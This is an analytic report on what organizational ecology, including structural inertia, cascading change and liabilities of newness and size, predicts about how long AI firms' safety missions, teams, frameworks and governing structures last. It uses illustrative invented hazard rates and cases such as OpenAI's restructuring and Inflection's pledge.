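# What organizational ecology predicts about the survival of safety commitments inside AI firms

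## What organizational ecology studies and what a safety commitment is

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies how populations of organizations evolve as new ones form and existing ones change or die. Its founding text is "The Population Ecology of Organizations", a 1977 article by the American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman. Researchers have since applied the approach to newspapers, breweries, labor unions, banks, restaurants and semiconductor makers, usually by tracing a whole industry over decades and asking why some organizations lasted longer than others.

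The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are a young population, and several of them have, unusually, made public commitments to limit the harm their own products may do. Organizational ecologists measure persistence, so their work is relevant to whether such commitments last under competition, growth and new leadership. It applies imperfectly, though, because the theory predicts the survival of organizations rather than of the commitments they make, and a firm may survive because it dropped a commitment.

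### Adaptation or selection

Suppose most firms in an industry once had some feature, and twenty years later few do. The firms may have given it up, which would be adaptation, a change that an existing organization makes to itself. Or firms with the feature may have failed or shrunk while firms without it started up and grew. This would be selection, which can change an industry even if no firm gives up the feature. Counting the firms with the feature at the start and at the end doesn't show which happened.

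In the 1960s and early 1970s, most theorists assumed that organizations adapt. As Haveman and David (2008) describe it in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, they assumed that an organization's leaders could survey its surroundings and work out what to do, and that the organization could then easily change its strategy and structure to match. Hannan and Freeman disputed that organizations could change so easily. They argued that strong pressures hold an organization's main features in place, which the field calls structural inertia, so most change in a population must come from some organizations dying and others being founded. Hannan, in *Research*, an outline of his career's work, still calls selection "a prime motor of population change". The dispute soon spread beyond ecology, and Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, listed it among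 six debates across the whole discipline.

Neither side won outright. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, restated the classical position, but they also found that ecologists had paid little attention to change inside existing organizations and that the few studies of it had produced conflicting results. They recommended tracking the rates at which organizations appear, die and change together. By the time of Haveman and David's review, the evidence had grown, and it suggested that change generally harms the organizations that attempt it, although they often attempt it anyway.

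If safety commitments disappear through adaptation, the explanation lies inside the firm, with executives and directors who decide that a promise has become too expensive. If they disappear through selection, nobody has to break a promise. Firms that spend heavily on caution could raise less money and win fewer customers than firms that never promised anything, and the typical developer would become less careful even though no individual developer had changed. Persuading today's leaders to keep their word would not prevent this. Selection could also favor careful firms if customers, insurers or governments came to prefer them.

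### The AI developers as a population

Haveman and David define a population as a set of organizations that depend on the same material and cultural environment. In practice, researchers group organizations with similar products, resources and identities. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, fit that description fairly well because they compete for the same chips, researchers, investors and customers.

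The best-known of them are American. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, exist mainly to build such models. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are older, broader businesses with AI laboratories or model-building divisions. Elon Musk's xAI is also American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers.

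The boundary of the population is less obvious than the list makes it look. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six firms that could serve as the population: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the Forum, an industry nonprofit, admits only firms that can show a commitment to safety as well as the ability to build frontier models. A researcher who used its membership as the population would leave out the firms most likely to have no commitments, and so overestimate how common and durable commitments are. Ecologists also prefer populations with hundreds or thousands of members, and nobody can estimate a failure rate precisely from six firms, or from twelve. Much of the evidence about AI companies therefore has to come by analogy from other industries.

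Researchers also need to define founding and mortality, the births and deaths of organizations, before they can count them. Singh and Lumsden note that some researchers date a founding from when an organization begins to take in resources and turn out products, and others from its legal incorporation. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, established a for-profit business in 2019 and later turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Depending on the rule, this is either one organization with a long history or a nonprofit and a separate, much younger company. Deaths can be just as hard to classify. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), a Chinese profile of the four leading American developers, reports that xAI has merged with Musk's rocket company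 SpaceX. xAI's models and many of its staff carry on, but it no longer exists as an independent organization.

### Four things a firm can commit

In this report, a safety commitment is a mission, team, written policy or governing structure by which an AI firm binds itself to limit the harm its systems may do. The four differ in who can undo them.

A firm's mission is its declared purpose. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, benefits all of humanity.

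A safety team is a group of employees whose job is to find or reduce the dangers of the firm's systems. For example, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how to control AI more capable than people, and disbanded it the following year.

Written commitments are published promises about conduct. The most detailed are safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and state what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example, in 2023.

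The governing structure determines who has the legal power to overrule the firm's managers. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

A firm can lose one of these and keep the rest, so asking whether it has kept its commitment to safety is usually too coarse. They also depend on one another. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from an advocacy group that follows the case, calls one of them the most important: in decisions about safety and security, directors must consider only the mission. That rule is part of the governing structure, but it may constrain directors little if the mission is vague. The mission's wording has changed over the years. OpenAI maintains that the changes all served the same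 goal, but the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, in an analysis published by Fortune (2026), objects that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's now explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for it.

### Three ways a commitment ends

If the firm dies or another firm absorbs it, its commitments lapse unless the new owner takes them over. Organizational ecology was built to predict this ending.

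The firm may instead stay in business but withdraw the commitment by closing the team, deleting the clause or changing the charter. Outsiders can often see the withdrawal, though people may disagree about whether a change of wording has ended anything, as in the dispute over OpenAI's mission.

A commitment can also stay on paper while people in the firm stop following it. Sociologists call this decoupling, and the classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that organizations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which helps the organization get money and survive, whether or not they do anything useful. Safety departments are one of their examples of units that firms value without measuring what they contribute. But the expected procedures often get in the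 way of daily work. Enforcing them strictly would make the organization less efficient and dropping them would damage its standing, so it keeps them and avoids inspecting too closely whether anyone follows them. Outsiders and employees assume good faith, and the arrangement can last for a long time.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where output is hard to judge. A buyer or a government can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate. AI firms arguably have both kinds of output. Customers find out quickly whether a model writes working code, but few outsiders can tell whether a firm tested a model for dangerous abilities as thoroughly as its policy requires. If the argument holds, safety procedures are more prone to decoupling than almost anything else these companies do.

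This failure differs from a related one, in which people carry out a policy faithfully but it does not achieve its purpose. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on decoupling, calls this a gap between means and ends. It argues that this gap is more common than the one between policy and practice, which has drawn attention away from it. A developer might run every test it promised and learn nothing about the danger that mattered. The commitment would still exist, but no study of its survival would show that it doesn't work.

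### Putting numbers on survival

The basic quantity in survival studies is the hazard, the rate at which an event happens to those that have not yet had it. If 100 commitments are in force and about five end in the next year, the yearly hazard is roughly 0.05. The following year's hazard applies only to the 95 or so that remain.

When the hazard h stays constant, the number of survivors shrinks at every moment in proportion to how many are left, and the share still alive after t years is

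S(t) = exp(−ht)

where exp is the exponential function. Where several endings compete, and each commitment counts under whichever comes first, their hazards add.

This example uses invented numbers. Each year, a commitment faces a hazard of 0.05 that its firm dies or is absorbed by another, 0.15 that the firm withdraws it, and 0.10 that it stays on paper but the firm stops following it (decoupling). The hazards total 0.30, so the share surviving after five years is exp(−0.30 × 5) = exp(−1.5), or about 22%. The other 78% divide in proportion to the hazards. Of 100 commitments, 22 remain in force, 13 ended with their firms, 39 were withdrawn and 26 were decoupled.

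Someone who relied on published documents would count the 26 dead letters as surviving commitments while they remain published. That gives an apparent survival rate of 48%, more than double the true rate.

The formula also shows which ending matters most. With these numbers, preventing every corporate death would raise five-year survival only from 22% to 29%, while preventing every withdrawal would raise it to 47% if the other hazards stayed the same. But making withdrawal harder could increase the risk of hidden neglect, because a firm that cannot withdraw a promise without a scandal has a stronger reason to keep it on paper and neglect it in practice, which is the situation Meyer and Rowan describe.

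Real hazards are seldom constant, and most of organizational ecology studies what raises and lowers them. Assuming a constant hazard is still useful because it shows how a yearly risk that sounds modest can end most of a set of promises within five years.

### When dropping the promise helps the firm

The same invented figures show that many firms can outlive their commitments. With a hazard of 0.05, about 78 of 100 firms would still exist after five years, but only 22 of those would still honor the commitment. A conventional ecological study would count all 78 as survivors, including the roughly 56 that no longer honored it.

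The example even favors the theory, because it assumes that a firm's risk of death is the same whether or not it keeps its promise. If keeping a commitment costs money or delays products, abandoning it would lower that risk, and the forces that help organizations survive would work against the commitment. But if customers and regulators punish firms that abandon their promises, those same forces would help preserve it. Which of these holds for a given commitment is an empirical question that a finding about the lifespans of firms does not settle.

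Some research gets closer by measuring how long organizations take to change. Singh and Lumsden describe a study by Ari Ginsberg and Ann Buchholtz of American health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee, as they converted from nonprofit to for-profit status after a sharp change in their environment. The event studied was conversion, which the organizations survived, and older organizations took longer to convert.

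Research on practices that firms abandon is even closer to the question, though it comes mostly from institutional sociology, a related and sometimes competing field. Haveman and David cite research by Christina Ahmadjian and Patricia Robinson on Japanese companies that had guaranteed their employees permanent jobs. Poor performance led the first firms to break the guarantee, and the rate of abandonment rose as more firms cut staff. A national custom supported those guarantees but doesn't support AI firms' promises, so the comparison probably understates how easily an AI developer could retreat. It does suggest that the hazard of withdrawal, which the example above fixed at 0.15, depends partly on what a firm's rivals have already done.

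## Why organizations resist change, and which parts resist most

Some promises are harder for a firm to withdraw than others. Hannan and Freeman tried to explain why in a 1984 article, "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change". In 1977 they had mostly assumed inertia, but in 1984 they derived it from selection and ranked the parts of an organization by how strongly each resists change.

### How selection produces inertia

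Customers, members and investors want organizations to be reliable and accountable. According to the summary of the argument in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991), formal organizations are better at both than looser groups of people. They deliver what they promised on time and at the expected quality, and they can document the rules and decisions behind their actions. People may value reliability more than efficiency. The American airline Eastern guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle, and it kept spare aircraft to honor the guarantee. On June 12, 1961, it flew a plane for one passenger who didn't fit on the scheduled flight, and the publicity more than made up for the loss. Accountability matters most when the product is risky. A hospital, for example, has to be able to show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures, even if the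 patient does not recover.

An organization can be reliable and accountable only if it does much the same thing tomorrow as it did today. Hannan and Freeman called such a structure reproducible. Organizations achieve it by formalizing their goals and standardizing their routines, and both make change harder because members come to depend on the existing arrangements and defend them. Attempting major change also interrupts reliable performance, at least for a while, which raises the risk of failure. Organizations with stable structures therefore survive more often, and after enough time most of the survivors are hard to change. On this account, inertia is a by-product of reliable performance and isn't necessarily a sign of bad management.

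*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) formally derives a version of this result, showing that the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. The population of AI developers is young and still open to newcomers, so selection has had little time to remove the changeable firms. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect inertia among AI developers than among old insurance companies, for example. Inertia also doesn't depend on whether a structure is worth keeping, so a developer founded without any concern for safety would become as hard to change as a careful one.

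Hannan and Freeman call an organization's structure highly inert when the organization reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. By that standard, an AI developer that reorganizes every year may still be inert if its models and competitors change every few months. Some revisions to a safety framework are needed to keep it effective. A framework that nobody has touched for three years has survived, but it may no longer protect anyone if its tests were designed for much weaker models.

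### The ranking of core features

Hannan and Freeman divided an organization into a core, which is hard to change, and a periphery. They put four features in the core and ranked them roughly, hardest to change first:

1. the mission, meaning the stated goals with which the organization wins legitimacy and other resources;
2. the form of authority, together with the terms of exchange between the organization and its members;
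3. the core technology, including equipment, infrastructure and the skills of the staff;
4. the marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning which kinds of customers it serves and how it attracts resources.

They expected changes in these features to be rare and to raise the risk of death greatly. They argued that organization charts and dealings with particular outsiders are easier to change because such changes meet fewer moral and political objections and don't call the organization's identity into question. They gave the example of a university, where teachers replace textbooks all the time but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extraordinarily difficult, because the curriculum defines the university's identity and is the basis for distributing resources among its departments.

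An AI firm's safety mission belongs at the top of this ranking. If the ranking is right, firms should change their stated purpose less often than any other feature, and those that do change it should run the greatest risk of failing. The governing structure ranks second because it determines who may overrule whom.

Safety frameworks are hard to place in this ranking. A framework that sets the conditions under which a firm may train or release a model is close to the core technology, and one that reassures corporate customers is partly marketing. But a firm could delete the document and keep the same chips, engineers and customers, which suggests that frameworks belong at the lower edge of the core or just outside it. A safety team is a unit on the organization chart and so belongs to the periphery. The ranking therefore predicts that firms will drop safety teams first, then frameworks, then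 governing structures, and finally missions.

That order does not measure how much each commitment restrains the firm. A mission may last because it is vague enough to fit whatever the firm decides to do, and the firm may soon disband a safety team for obstructing its plans.

### The cost of changing and the value of the change

Change can affect an organization's chances of survival in two ways, which researchers often confuse. Process effects come from the disruption that any change causes. Content effects depend on whether the new state suits the environment better than the old one. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (2003), credit this framework to William Barnett and Glenn Carroll (1995). A firm harmed by the disruption can still benefit from the new state if it survives long enough to complete the change.

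The statistical models in this field usually treat such effects as multipliers of the hazard. Take a firm with a yearly hazard of failure of 0.05, as in the earlier example, and suppose that a reorganization multiplies it by 1.7 for one year. If the new arrangement then halves the original hazard, the total over five years is

0.05 × 1.7 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.185

and the chance of surviving all five years is exp(−0.185), or about 83%. A firm that never reorganized would have a 78% chance. If the new arrangement turned out to be no better than the old one, the chance would be 75%. So a harmful change and a beneficial one leave most firms alive, and the fate of a single firm shows very little about which kind it made.

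Strictly speaking, inertia theory is about the process effect. It implies that changing an organization's core is dangerous in itself, even when the result would be good. This gives a safety commitment some protection, because executives who want to drop it face the disruption of the change as well as any loss of trust. But the protection is temporary if the disruption ends with the reorganization while the savings from dropping the commitment continue.

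### When one change forces others

In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll withdrew part of the 1984 theory, the fixed list of four core features, which they now considered unfounded. They noted that the list had not constrained researchers much, since researchers had counted a very wide variety of features as core. Dobrev and colleagues give the example of one study that treated replacing a chief executive as a peripheral change and another that treated replacing an editor-in-chief as a core change.

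They proposed asking instead how many other changes a given change sets off. They described an organization's formal structure as a system of rules, some of which one unit imposes on another. When a unit changes its rules, the units under it may no longer comply. As those units adjust, they may put others out of compliance. A feature is core to the extent that changing it starts a long cascade of this kind.

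The model is simple enough to work through with three units. Let p be the probability that a change in one unit puts a unit directly under it in breach. If the top unit directs the other two and they are otherwise unconnected, a change at the top forces 2p further changes on average. If the three form a chain of command, the expected number is p + p². If the top unit directs both others and the middle unit also directs the bottom one, it is 2p + p². Hannan and colleagues call this number the centrality of the unit where the change began. Multiplying it by the average time a unit needs to adjust, which they call viscosity, gives the expected total time the units spend reorganizing:

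total time = viscosity × centrality

If p is 0.5 and each adjustment takes four months, a change at the top causes four months of reorganization in the first structure, three in the chain and five in the third. A change in a unit that directs no others causes no reorganization beyond that unit's own.

The longer units spend reorganizing, the more opportunities they miss. This leaves the organization with fewer resources, and organizations with fewer resources die more often. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive told the units involved to "keep the plane flying", because pilots who concentrate on a warning light have been known to forget to fly. The danger from reorganizing should be greatest in organizations whose units are densely connected and slow to adjust.

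These theorems depend on simplifying assumptions, such as p being the same for every pair of units in an organization, and the article did not test them against data. It also covers only one of the four kinds of process that Hannan and colleagues say delay or prevent change. The others are learning, political conflict over interests, and the identities and moral weight that people attach to existing arrangements. Moral attachment may matter most for a safety mission.

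The model is still useful here because it measures how much depends on a safety commitment, whatever the commitment is called. A firm might have two safety teams of equal size, one that writes research papers and advises on request, and another that must approve every release, so product teams plan their schedules around its tests. The two look alike on an organization chart, and the 1984 ranking would put both in the periphery. In the cascade model, the advisory team has a centrality of zero, and managers can close it without forcing other units to change. Closing the other team would force each product team to rework its release process. A firm that wanted its safety team to last could therefore make other units depend on it, though this would also give those units more reason to want it closed.

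Many promises in safety frameworks apply only once a model reaches a certain capability. Hannan and colleagues point out that an organization automatically satisfies a conditional rule while the condition doesn't hold, and that people tend to forget rules that have long been inactive. When such a rule finally applies, the organization may discover a violation that nobody foresaw. By the same reasoning, a conditional safety promise is probably easiest to withdraw before it first applies, because no unit has yet had to organize its work around it.

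### Evidence from carmakers and airlines

The automobile study by Dobrev and colleagues is one of the larger tests of what happens to firms that change. It covers the American car industry from 1885 to 1981, excluding the Second World War, and includes 2,051 exits in which a firm disbanded, moved to another industry or disappeared for unknown reasons. The researchers measured each firm's position by the range of engine power across its models, and counted a change whenever the midpoint of that range moved from one year to the next.

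On average, changing position had no statistically significant effect on a firm's risk of exit, but the effect depended on firm size. For firms making between about six cars and one million cars a year, a change raised the risk. At around 2,600 cars a year, the risk was about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. For the very largest producers, a change lowered the risk. Change raised the risk less for firms with a wide range of engines, perhaps because they had experience moving resources between products. A second analysis, which tried to correct for firms choosing whether to change, gave similar results, although the lower risk among the largest firms became less certain.

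This supports the idea of a process effect, but it may be limited evidence about changes to the core. Carmakers moved their midpoint in roughly half of the firm-years in the data. A change that frequent is hard to describe as a change of identity, and at most it belongs to marketing strategy, the lowest of Hannan and Freeman's four features.

Kelly and Amburgey found no such effect among American airlines. They studied 136 of the 178 government-certified carriers from 1962 to 1985, a period that included the industry's deregulation in October 1978. They recorded four kinds of strategic change: moving from one product (such as passengers or cargo) to several, moving back to one, diversifying into other businesses, and selling those businesses off. None of the four had a significant effect on failure. Based on the theory, they also expected airlines to change strategy more often after deregulation,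 but airlines did not, and they diversified or divested less often than before.

The study contained only 62 failures and 10 to 34 changes of each kind, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one among mid-sized carmakers. Kelly and Amburgey acknowledged that they had tested only strategy, and that goals, authority and technology still needed study.

In a 1986 study of voluntary organizations by Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker, changes of service area and sponsor were associated with a higher risk of failure, but changes of goals and structure were not. Organizations that replaced their chief executive were less likely to fail. Heather Haveman studied savings and loan associations in California and found that three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no clear effect. According to Dobrev and colleagues, most studies find that changing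 the core raises the risk. The ranking of core features has weaker support. It puts goals first, but the study of voluntary organizations, the most direct test of that placement described here, did not link changing goals to a higher risk of failure.

Carmakers and airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, a pattern that Kelly and Amburgey call momentum. A carmaker that had shifted position 17 times was about twice as likely to shift again as one that never had. Among airlines, a change of one type generally made other types less likely. If AI firms behave the same way, rewriting a mission or framework once makes a second rewrite more likely. But the pattern would also appear if some firms were more prone to change from the beginning, in which case the first rewrite would reflect that tendency rather than cause the second.

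### AI firms that changed and kept growing

OpenAI has changed both of the top-ranked features by rewording its mission and changing its legal form. Anthropic has revised its scaling policy, a lower-ranked commitment, and has kept growing since. Neither firm appears to have come close to failing because of these changes.

Survival after a mission change is weak evidence against the theory. Suppose that six developers changed their missions and all six survived the next five years. With the invented hazards used above, that result would be only about 1.2 times as likely if the changes were harmless as if they were purely disruptive. Observers also pay attention to OpenAI because it succeeded. A small laboratory that rewrote its mission and collapsed would attract much less notice.

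Frequency is a better test, because Hannan and Freeman said that such changes are rare, and OpenAI made several in about a decade. A defender of the theory could answer that the technology changed even faster, so OpenAI was inert by comparison. This fits the definition of inertia, but without an independent measure of how fast the environment changes, the same answer could be used to excuse any amount of change.

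Alternatively, the disruption may have been real but outweighed by the content effects. A legal form that makes it easier to raise money greatly benefits a firm that needs enormous amounts of computing power. Hannan and colleagues had to explain a similar case, General Motors, which reorganized thoroughly in 1920 and went on to dominate its industry. They suggest that the disruption was significant, and would have severely damaged the company if its competitors had not been in similar trouble while the market was expanding massively. AI developers have also been reorganizing in a booming market. If this explanation is correct, the same changes would be much more dangerous in a slump, and firms that can abandon a commitment with little harm to themselves today might suffer more for doing so later.

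Safety may never have been a core feature of these firms, which is the most worrying possibility for anyone relying on their commitments. In that case, OpenAI could change the wording of its mission because little else depended on it, just as a university can change a textbook.

Growth figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a record of what happened inside the firm could. For each change, a researcher would need to know which other units had to alter their own rules, how long that took, what opportunities the firm missed in the meantime, and how it later performed against rivals that had left the same feature alone. If safety was peripheral, there should be almost no cascade and no measurable disruption. If content effects prevailed, there should be a cascade and temporary setbacks, such as delayed products or departing staff, followed by better performance than before.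 It would count seriously against the theory if many firms went through long cascades without setbacks at any stage.

The public record allows only a guess about whether the ranking holds at OpenAI. The company needed the consent of two attorneys general to change its legal form, and they demanded concessions in return. Legal form therefore looks like a core feature, although much of the resistance came from the law and not from the routines and internal interests that Hannan and Freeman had in mind. Rewording the mission seems to have met less resistance, even though the ranking puts missions above authority. The Superalignment team, which the ranking would place in the periphery, lasted about a year. So in this one firm the bottom of the ranking fits and the top two places look reversed, probably because outsiders could enforce the legal structure and nobody could enforce the mission's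 wording.

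## Age, size and growth

The earlier examples held every hazard constant, but in real populations an organization's risk of failure changes as it ages and grows. If promises behave at all like organizations, a pledge made last year and one made ten years ago should face different risks.

### How the risk of death changes with age

In 1965 the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations fail more often than old ones, and called this the liability of newness. In Singh and Lumsden's account, people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and get used to working with one another, which takes time and effort. Its established competitors already have customers who know them. Hannan and Freeman's inertia theory also implies that the death rate is highest at founding and then falls, because an organization's structure becomes more reproducible with age.

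The curve can also fall with age when no organization becomes safer. Suppose half the firms in a new industry are badly run and face a constant yearly hazard of 0.40, while the other half face a constant 0.05. The average hazard at the start is 0.225. After five years most of the badly run firms have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.10, although no firm's own risk has changed. According to Singh and Lumsden, Hannan allowed for such hidden differences in a 1988 analysis and still found that risk declined with age, so they probably don't account for the whole effect. Old safety pledges raise the same question, because a pledge that has lasted ten years may have become harder to break or may never have been tested by a reason to break it.

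Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, tested Stinchcombe's hypothesis on business firms and concluded that it described their risk poorly. They proposed a liability of adolescence instead, in which the risk of failure starts low, rises to a peak and then declines. A new firm starts with money, equipment and goodwill, and according to the reference entry *Organizational Ecology*, the danger comes when these run out. A company with two years of cash is unlikely to close in its first six months, however poor its product. In the studies that Yang and Aldrich (2017) review, the rise may last only months, and the risk then falls over most of the organization's life.

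In the third curve, the risk of failure rises in old age. An organization's routines suit the conditions in which it started, and inertia keeps them in place while those conditions change. Ecologists call this the liability of obsolescence. They distinguish it from senescence, in which accumulated bureaucracy weakens an organization even if its environment stays the same.

The table gives invented yearly hazards, in percent, for an organization of age t.

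| Pattern | Formula | Founding | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | 3 + 17 × exp(−0.4t) | 20 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Adolescence | 15t × exp(−0.5t) | 0 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Obsolescence | 2 × exp(0.08t) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The first two patterns are nearly identical at two and five years and differ mainly in the first year, when an organization is most likely to die before it is recorded.

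German data show why researchers have disagreed. Wagner (1994) studied small firms that entered manufacturing between 1979 and 1982 and followed them until 1990. Their risk of exit tended to rise during the first years and fall afterwards, as the adolescence pattern predicts. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012), which covers West German workplaces from 1975 to 2006, supports the liability of newness, since workplaces up to five years old were substantially more likely to exit. It also found a liability of aging, with exit rates falling to a minimum before rising again. The two studies are compatible because, if the risk peaks in the second year, the youngest group as a whole will still exit more often than older workplaces.

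The liability of adolescence may be the better guide to when safety commitments fail. Like a new organization, a new pledge starts with an endowment, because it earns praise immediately and usually requires little sacrifice until a model reaches one of the pledge's thresholds or a competitor releases something first. If so, a pledge is most at risk when the firm first has to give something up, and a quiet first year is poor evidence that it will last.

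### Size, and why it is hard to separate from age

Small organizations also fail more often than large ones, a pattern called the liability of smallness. A small firm has limited reserves and may depend on one customer or investor. Larger organizations, like older ones, also tend to be more reliable and better able to account for their decisions.

Most organizations start small and the survivors grow, so old organizations are usually large. A study that ignores size will therefore attribute size's protective effect to age. A firm in trouble may also lay people off before it closes, so failure can cause small size as well as result from it. The two German studies also differ on size. *Establishment Exits in Germany* found that the risk of death fell with size, while Wagner found no clear connection between a firm's starting size and its chance of survival.

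To separate the effects of age and size, researchers need organizations that are old and small, or young and large. David Barron, Elizabeth West and Michael Hannan studied credit unions in New York City, many of which stayed small for decades, and found that the old, small ones were the most likely to fail. Once they accounted for size, age no longer looked like an advantage. In a 1999 article quoted in *Age dependence* (tomsekiguchi, 2007), Andrew Henderson lists their work among the evidence for obsolescence.

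The leading AI startups are young but already very large, and few of the populations in the classic studies contained organizations like them. Headcount understates their size because it leaves out their spending on computing. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), an account of the company's registration filing. If size is what protects organizations, Anthropic has far more protection than its five years would suggest, but money can't do much to help if the protection comes from the years people spend learning to work together.

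### What growth does inside a firm

Suppose a firm of 100 people triples its staff every year. After three years it has 2,700 employees, and if nobody has left, the original 100 make up 3.7% of them. If a fifth of the original group leaves each year, 51 remain, or 1.9%. In general the share is

share = (r / g)^t

where r is the fraction of early employees who stay each year, g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years. Growth does most of the work. With the same turnover but no growth, the original group would still be 51% of the firm. With tripling and no turnover, recruits outnumber it in less than eight months.

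Anthropic has grown at about this rate. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that it went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Over the whole period, its headcount almost exactly tripled each year on average. OpenAI has grown more slowly from a larger base. It had 375 employees in February 2023, by Pasricha's count, and 4,500 by March 2026, when Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported plans to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new staff would be in product development, engineering, research and sales.

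Even if nobody had ever left Anthropic, at most 18% of its employees would have joined before 2025, and at most 6% would have been there when it issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy. At most 8% of OpenAI's March 2026 staff were there in February 2023. Nearly everyone who now has to carry out these firms' older commitments joined after those commitments were made.

Whether this dilutes the commitment depends on who the recruits are. Suppose that all 100 original employees cared about safety and that half of the recruits do. After three years of tripling without turnover, 52% of the firm cares. If 80% of recruits do, the figure is 81%. In both cases the result is within two percentage points of the share among recruits, even though every early employee stayed. A firm with a well-known mission may attract people who share it, and Anthropic could plausibly have more such applicants now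 than when few people had heard of it. The company also attracts people for other reasons. Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, so the wealth of many recruits depends heavily on the share price.

Headcount also doesn't determine power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a special class of employee stock votes only on limited ones. The founders can make up about one in 750 employees and still win a vote, but their weakness is that they no longer see most of the work.

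Growing firms deal with that problem by replacing personal oversight with formal rules. If each manager supervises eight people, a firm of 85 needs three levels below the chief executive and a firm of 5,300 needs five. The founder of the smaller firm can walk over and ask why a training run looks odd. In the larger firm, the news passes up through several people, each with some reason to make it sound better, and the founder relies on procedures written in advance, such as a safety framework.

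This should help written commitments, because newcomers don't have to share the founders' worries to follow a rule that requires a certain test before release. It also makes decoupling easier. In the tripling example, two thirds of the employees have been there less than a year. They can learn from a document which test to run, but seldom what the test was meant to catch or when a passing result should worry them.

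### What became of Inflection's pledge

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety. The promises included outside scrutiny of their products and the sharing of information, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, was about a year old. Its statement on signing, *The precautionary principle*, called safety the reason the company existed.

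Eight months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, to build a consumer AI division. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to Inflection's models, but didn't buy the company. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, turned to selling AI to businesses, and later in 2024 stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

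Nobody appears to have withdrawn the pledge. Its model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best in July 2023, so a company that had stopped competing to build such models had little to comply with. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left, Inflection signed another pledge at the AI summit in Seoul, joining 15 other companies in promising to publish a safety framework. It was not among the twelve companies that the research group METR listed as having published one by March 2025.

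Registers of companies and pledges would therefore list Inflection as alive and its promises as in force, but in substance the commitment ended when the people who could have carried it out left. They went to Microsoft, which had signed the same White House document, so Microsoft's promise covered their later work. That was luck, because Inflection's pledge would not have covered their work at an employer that had made no promise.

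At about two years old, Inflection fits the timing in the usual account of adolescence but not the explanation. It had raised $1.3 billion only nine months earlier and wasn't visibly running out of money. Its endowment of scarce researchers and finished models gave larger firms something to take. Where larger firms want talent more than they want companies, a good endowment may shorten a small developer's life.

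Scale AI, a data-labeling company that joined the White House commitments in September 2023, sold 49% of itself to Meta in June 2025. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta as part of the deal, but the company stayed in business. xAI, which signed safety commitments in Seoul, has since become part of SpaceX. The buyer of a company normally has to honor its contracts and debts, but nobody has an obvious right to hold the buyer to a voluntary pledge unless a law requires the same thing.

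### Young promises in old firms

Google, Microsoft and Meta were huge businesses long before they made any commitments about frontier AI. Their age and size make them unlikely to fail, so their commitments should seldom end because the firm has failed. But those commitments are only a few years old, and the firms developed their routines for search, software and advertising. If the liability of newness applies to commitments, theirs should be at greater risk of withdrawal or neglect, and an old firm's inertia adds to that risk because a new rule has to displace existing habits.

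OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions are as old as the companies, so early routines and hiring formed around them. Founders' first designs for an organization can have lasting effects, so safety commitments at these firms should be relatively durable. But the firms themselves are young, which makes them more likely than older firms to fail or be bought.

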